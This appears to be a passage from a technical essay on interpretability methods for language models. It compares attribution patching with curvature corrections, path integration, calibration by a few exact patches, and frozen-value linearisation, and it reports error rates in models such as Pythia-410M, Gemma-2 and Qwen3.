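The correction works well for most components. In Pythia-410M, it reduced the median error from 4.1 to 1.1 per cent for attention heads and from 45.4 to 13.6 per cent for the residual stream. One head in GPT-2 that detects repeated words had a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest, but the first-order estimate was 0.174, which ranked it 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404, which ranked it 12th but was still only about half the true value.

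For Pythia-410M on the names task, the correction more than doubled the error, from 22.3 to 47.5 per cent. Zhang and Wang attribute this to changes too large for the Taylor expansion. Adding a third-order term failed as well. Their solution is to divide the path into $K$ equal steps and to compute a new slope and a new curvature term at the start of each:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \left[ \frac{1}{K}\, g_k \cdot \delta + \frac{1}{2K^2}\, \delta^\top H_k\, \delta \right].$$

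The bound on the remaining error is proportional to $1/K^2$, where $K$ is the number of steps, so five steps make it 25 times smaller than one step does. On the saturated curve from "bad" to "good", the true effect is 0.995. One step gives 0.21, two give 1.56 and five give 0.991. In Pythia-410M, five steps reduced the error to 18.0 per cent, slightly below that of the plain estimate.

The curvature term can also serve as a warning of large errors. Zhang and Wang divide its absolute value by that of the first-order estimate and flag components with a ratio above 0.3. In Pythia-410M, the method flagged 40 per cent of the components and caught 89 per cent of those with an error above one half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged components had such an error.

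Kramár and colleagues have a different correction for estimates in which a direct and an indirect effect nearly cancel. They recompute the estimate once for each layer with the gradient through that layer set to zero, then average the absolute values. In the earlier example, the true total was 0.10 and the gradient gave 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01. Suppose the model has 12 layers and the indirect effect passes through one of them. Zeroing the gradient through that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, zeroing it through the component's own layer gives 0, and zeroing it through any of the other ten gives 0.01. Their formula divides the sum by 11, which gives 0.10. The exact match is a coincidence, but the component no longer looks unimportant. The method loses the sign of the effect and needs an extra backward pass for every layer.

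### The price of a correction

Like the trapezoid rule, the curvature term takes more compute than running the edited text, and each candidate token needs its own product $H\delta$. It therefore isn't useful for predicting the effect of a single token replacement.

The same objection applies to attention heads, since patching one head exactly takes one forward pass. To save time, Zhang and Wang describe computing one product for all components together and reading off each component's share. For component $i$, this gives

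$$\delta_i^\top H_{ii}\, \delta_i + \sum_{j \ne i} \delta_i^\top H_{ij}\, \delta_j .$$

The first part is the curvature needed for patching component $i$ alone. The sum describes how component $i$ interacts with all the other components, and those components don't change when only component $i$ is patched.

These interactions can be far larger than the term of interest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, measured both in Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 attention heads. The combined size of a head's interaction terms was typically 77 times that of its own curvature. One product with the Hessian took 0.13 seconds, as long as about 15 exact measurements, which took 0.009 seconds each when run 16 at a time.

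### Summing slopes along a path

Integrated gradients needs no second derivatives because it adds up slopes along a path from a baseline to the actual text. For one replaced token, the sum is the true effect of the replacement. Computing it takes many runs on vectors that don't correspond to any token, while a single run on the edited text would give the same effect.

When several words change at once, the method divides the total change in the output among them, and the shares depend on the path. Suppose the output is $xy$, where $x$ and $y$ each represent one word and go from 0 to 1. Moving them together gives each a score of one half. Moving $x$ first and $y$ second gives $x$ a score of 0 and $y$ a score of 1. Both pairs of scores add up to the correct total of 1.

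The same choice arises in patching. Zhang and Wang move one head's vector at a time, which in theory recovers the exact effect of patching that head. With ten steps and the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, this takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt, and a whole task takes about 25 days on one GPU. Moving all heads together takes ten backward passes per prompt, but the scores combine each head's effect and its interactions with other heads.

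Sanyal and Ren's 2021 method, which bends the path towards real words, doesn't make the total more accurate. Any continuous path gives the correct total if the steps are small enough, but small steps require points between words. If the path visited only real words, each step would be a full token replacement, and the method would add up ordinary first-order estimates.

A detour through a real word can increase the error. Let $r$ be the distance between the old and new embeddings, and let the curvature per unit of distance squared be at most $L$. The error of a single jump is then at most $\tfrac{1}{2}Lr^2$. Two equal steps along the straight line reduce this bound to $\tfrac{1}{4}Lr^2$, but two jumps through a third word at distance $r$ from both embeddings raise it to $Lr^2$. Such detours are hard to avoid in an embedding table like Qwen3-8B's, where most tokens have no close neighbour.

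A path through words also requires someone to choose the words, and when several positions change together, a different choice can give different shares. But the gradients come from more familiar inputs. Researchers can't use the total to confirm that the shares are better, because every path has the same total.

### An error that more steps do not remove

Integrating along one head's path should reproduce the true patching effect, as Zhang and Wang say in an appendix. They treat the method's accuracy as the best achievable. But they report, without explanation, that after ten steps the error on factual prompts was still 63.9 per cent in Pythia-410M, 40.6 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and 32.0 per cent in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

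Several results suggest that ten steps are enough. The method with five curvature steps evaluates the network at different points and uses different information, yet its error was within 0.5 percentage points of path integration's on each of these three tasks. If the steps were too coarse, we would expect the two methods' errors to differ, as they did for dates in GPT-2. We would also expect going from one to five curvature steps to reduce the error substantially, but in Pythia-410M it fell only from 65.6 to 64.4 per cent.

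Using more steps didn't reduce the error of path integration on the names task in Pythia-410M either. The error was 17.3 per cent with ten steps and 18.5 per cent with 35.

The two methods may therefore agree on one quantity but be compared against another. The paper's introduction describes inserting a vector from the original text into a run on the altered text, while its appendix on path integration describes starting with the original text and moving one head towards its altered value. These two patches generally have different effects, because the other components have different values in the two runs. If the true effects came from one direction and the estimates from the other, adding steps would not close the gap. The paper doesn't show that this happened, and both methods may instead have missed a sharp jump.

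Until someone finds the cause, it is unsafe to attribute the whole 69 per cent to curvature. The results for names in GPT-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B are easier to interpret because more steps removed most of the error there, as the theory predicts.

### Calibrating with a few exact measurements

Zhang and colleagues measure the error instead of deriving it. They run real patches on a small sample of components, compare the results with the estimates, and use the differences to correct the estimates they didn't check.

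In the simplest version, they choose 64 neurons from one layer so that small and large estimates are equally represented. They compute the median error in this sample and add it to every unchecked estimate. Then they take exact measurements of the 192 neurons with the largest estimates. A layer of Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 neurons, so these 256 measurements cover less than 2 per cent of the layer.

They compared this with using the same computing time for exact measurements of the largest estimates, without any correction. The average error was 17 per cent lower for names, 26 per cent lower for facts and 20 per cent lower for subject-verb agreement. In two larger Qwen3 models, it was 11 to 24 per cent lower. The errors were small to begin with, because a single neuron is a very small part of a replacement. The plain first-order estimates for Gemma's neurons were off by only 1.4 to 1.8 per cent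 of the total effect.

The correction works because the errors of many neurons have the same sign. Rounding may contribute, because every effect is the difference between a patched output and the same original output, so a rounding error in the original output shifts all the effects equally. When Zhang and colleagues scored the same estimates against reference values with a more precise final calculation, the advantage in Gemma fell to 10, 23 and 15 per cent. It returned almost completely when they also recalculated the sample with that precision, but they never ran the whole model at that precision.

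A second version uses a head's average error on some prompts to correct its average effect on others, which can work if the estimate for that head is usually wrong by the same amount. With 1,600 exact measurements from 50 prompts, this reduced the error in the average effects on factual prompts by 75 per cent in Qwen3-8B and 79 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. On the names task in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52 per cent. The measurements covered only heads with large estimates on each prompt, and a head's error in those cases may differ from its usual error.

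These experiments corrected estimates for neurons and heads rather than tokens, but the simple version would be easy to try on token replacements. However, adding the same number to every candidate at one position doesn't change their order, so it can't help a search find a better word among those it hasn't tested. Replacements also push the output in both directions, so the correction can make some estimates worse. In the invented example with "a good film", the median error is about −0.2, and adding it would change the estimate for "great" from +0.01 to −0.19, although the true effect is +1.0.

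The second version looks more promising for tokens because it could learn a separate correction for each replacement. If the estimate for changing "good" to "bad" were too small in most reviews, a few dozen forward passes would be enough to detect this. The correction would work less well on new reviews if the error varied a lot with the surrounding words.

### A matrix that reproduces one output

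Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, reports a result that seems to contradict all these measurements of curvature. For a given text, he constructs one matrix for each position such that multiplying the token embeddings by these matrices and adding the results reproduces the model's final vector:

$$y^* = \sum_i J_i^+ x_i^* .$$

The error is about one part in a million in 32-bit arithmetic. Golden shows this for models with up to 70 billion parameters from several families, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3.

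To obtain the matrices, Golden runs the model on the text and freezes certain internal values, including the attention weights, the denominators of the normalisations and part of each activation function. Ali and colleagues froze the first two to improve gradient times input. With all of Golden's values frozen, the rest of the calculation is linear in the embeddings, but an edited text would produce different values.

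The activation function $x \cdot \sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, shows the difference. At $x = 2$, the sigmoid is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. Freezing the sigmoid gives the linear function $0.881x$, which gives the correct output at $x = 2$. The table compares the linear function's predictions with the ordinary gradient's when $x$ changes.

| Change in $x$ | True change in output | Prediction with frozen sigmoid | First-order estimate |
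|---|---|---|---|
| 2 → 2.1 | 0.109 | 0.088 | 0.109 |
| 2 → −2 | −2.00 | −3.52 | −4.36 |

For a small change, the frozen function is wrong by about a fifth, while the gradient is almost exact. Both are far off for a large change. The frozen function happens to be closer here, but that isn't guaranteed.

Reproducing one output is a weak requirement. For any function and any nonzero input $x^*$ with output $y^*$, the matrix $y^* x^{*\top} / \|x^*\|^2$ maps $x^*$ to $y^*$ exactly, however strongly the function curves. Golden's matrices contain more information than this one because they follow the model's actual calculation, and he uses them to study which concepts contribute to a prediction. But he states that they reproduce the output only at the given input, not near it, and that he has to recompute them for every text.
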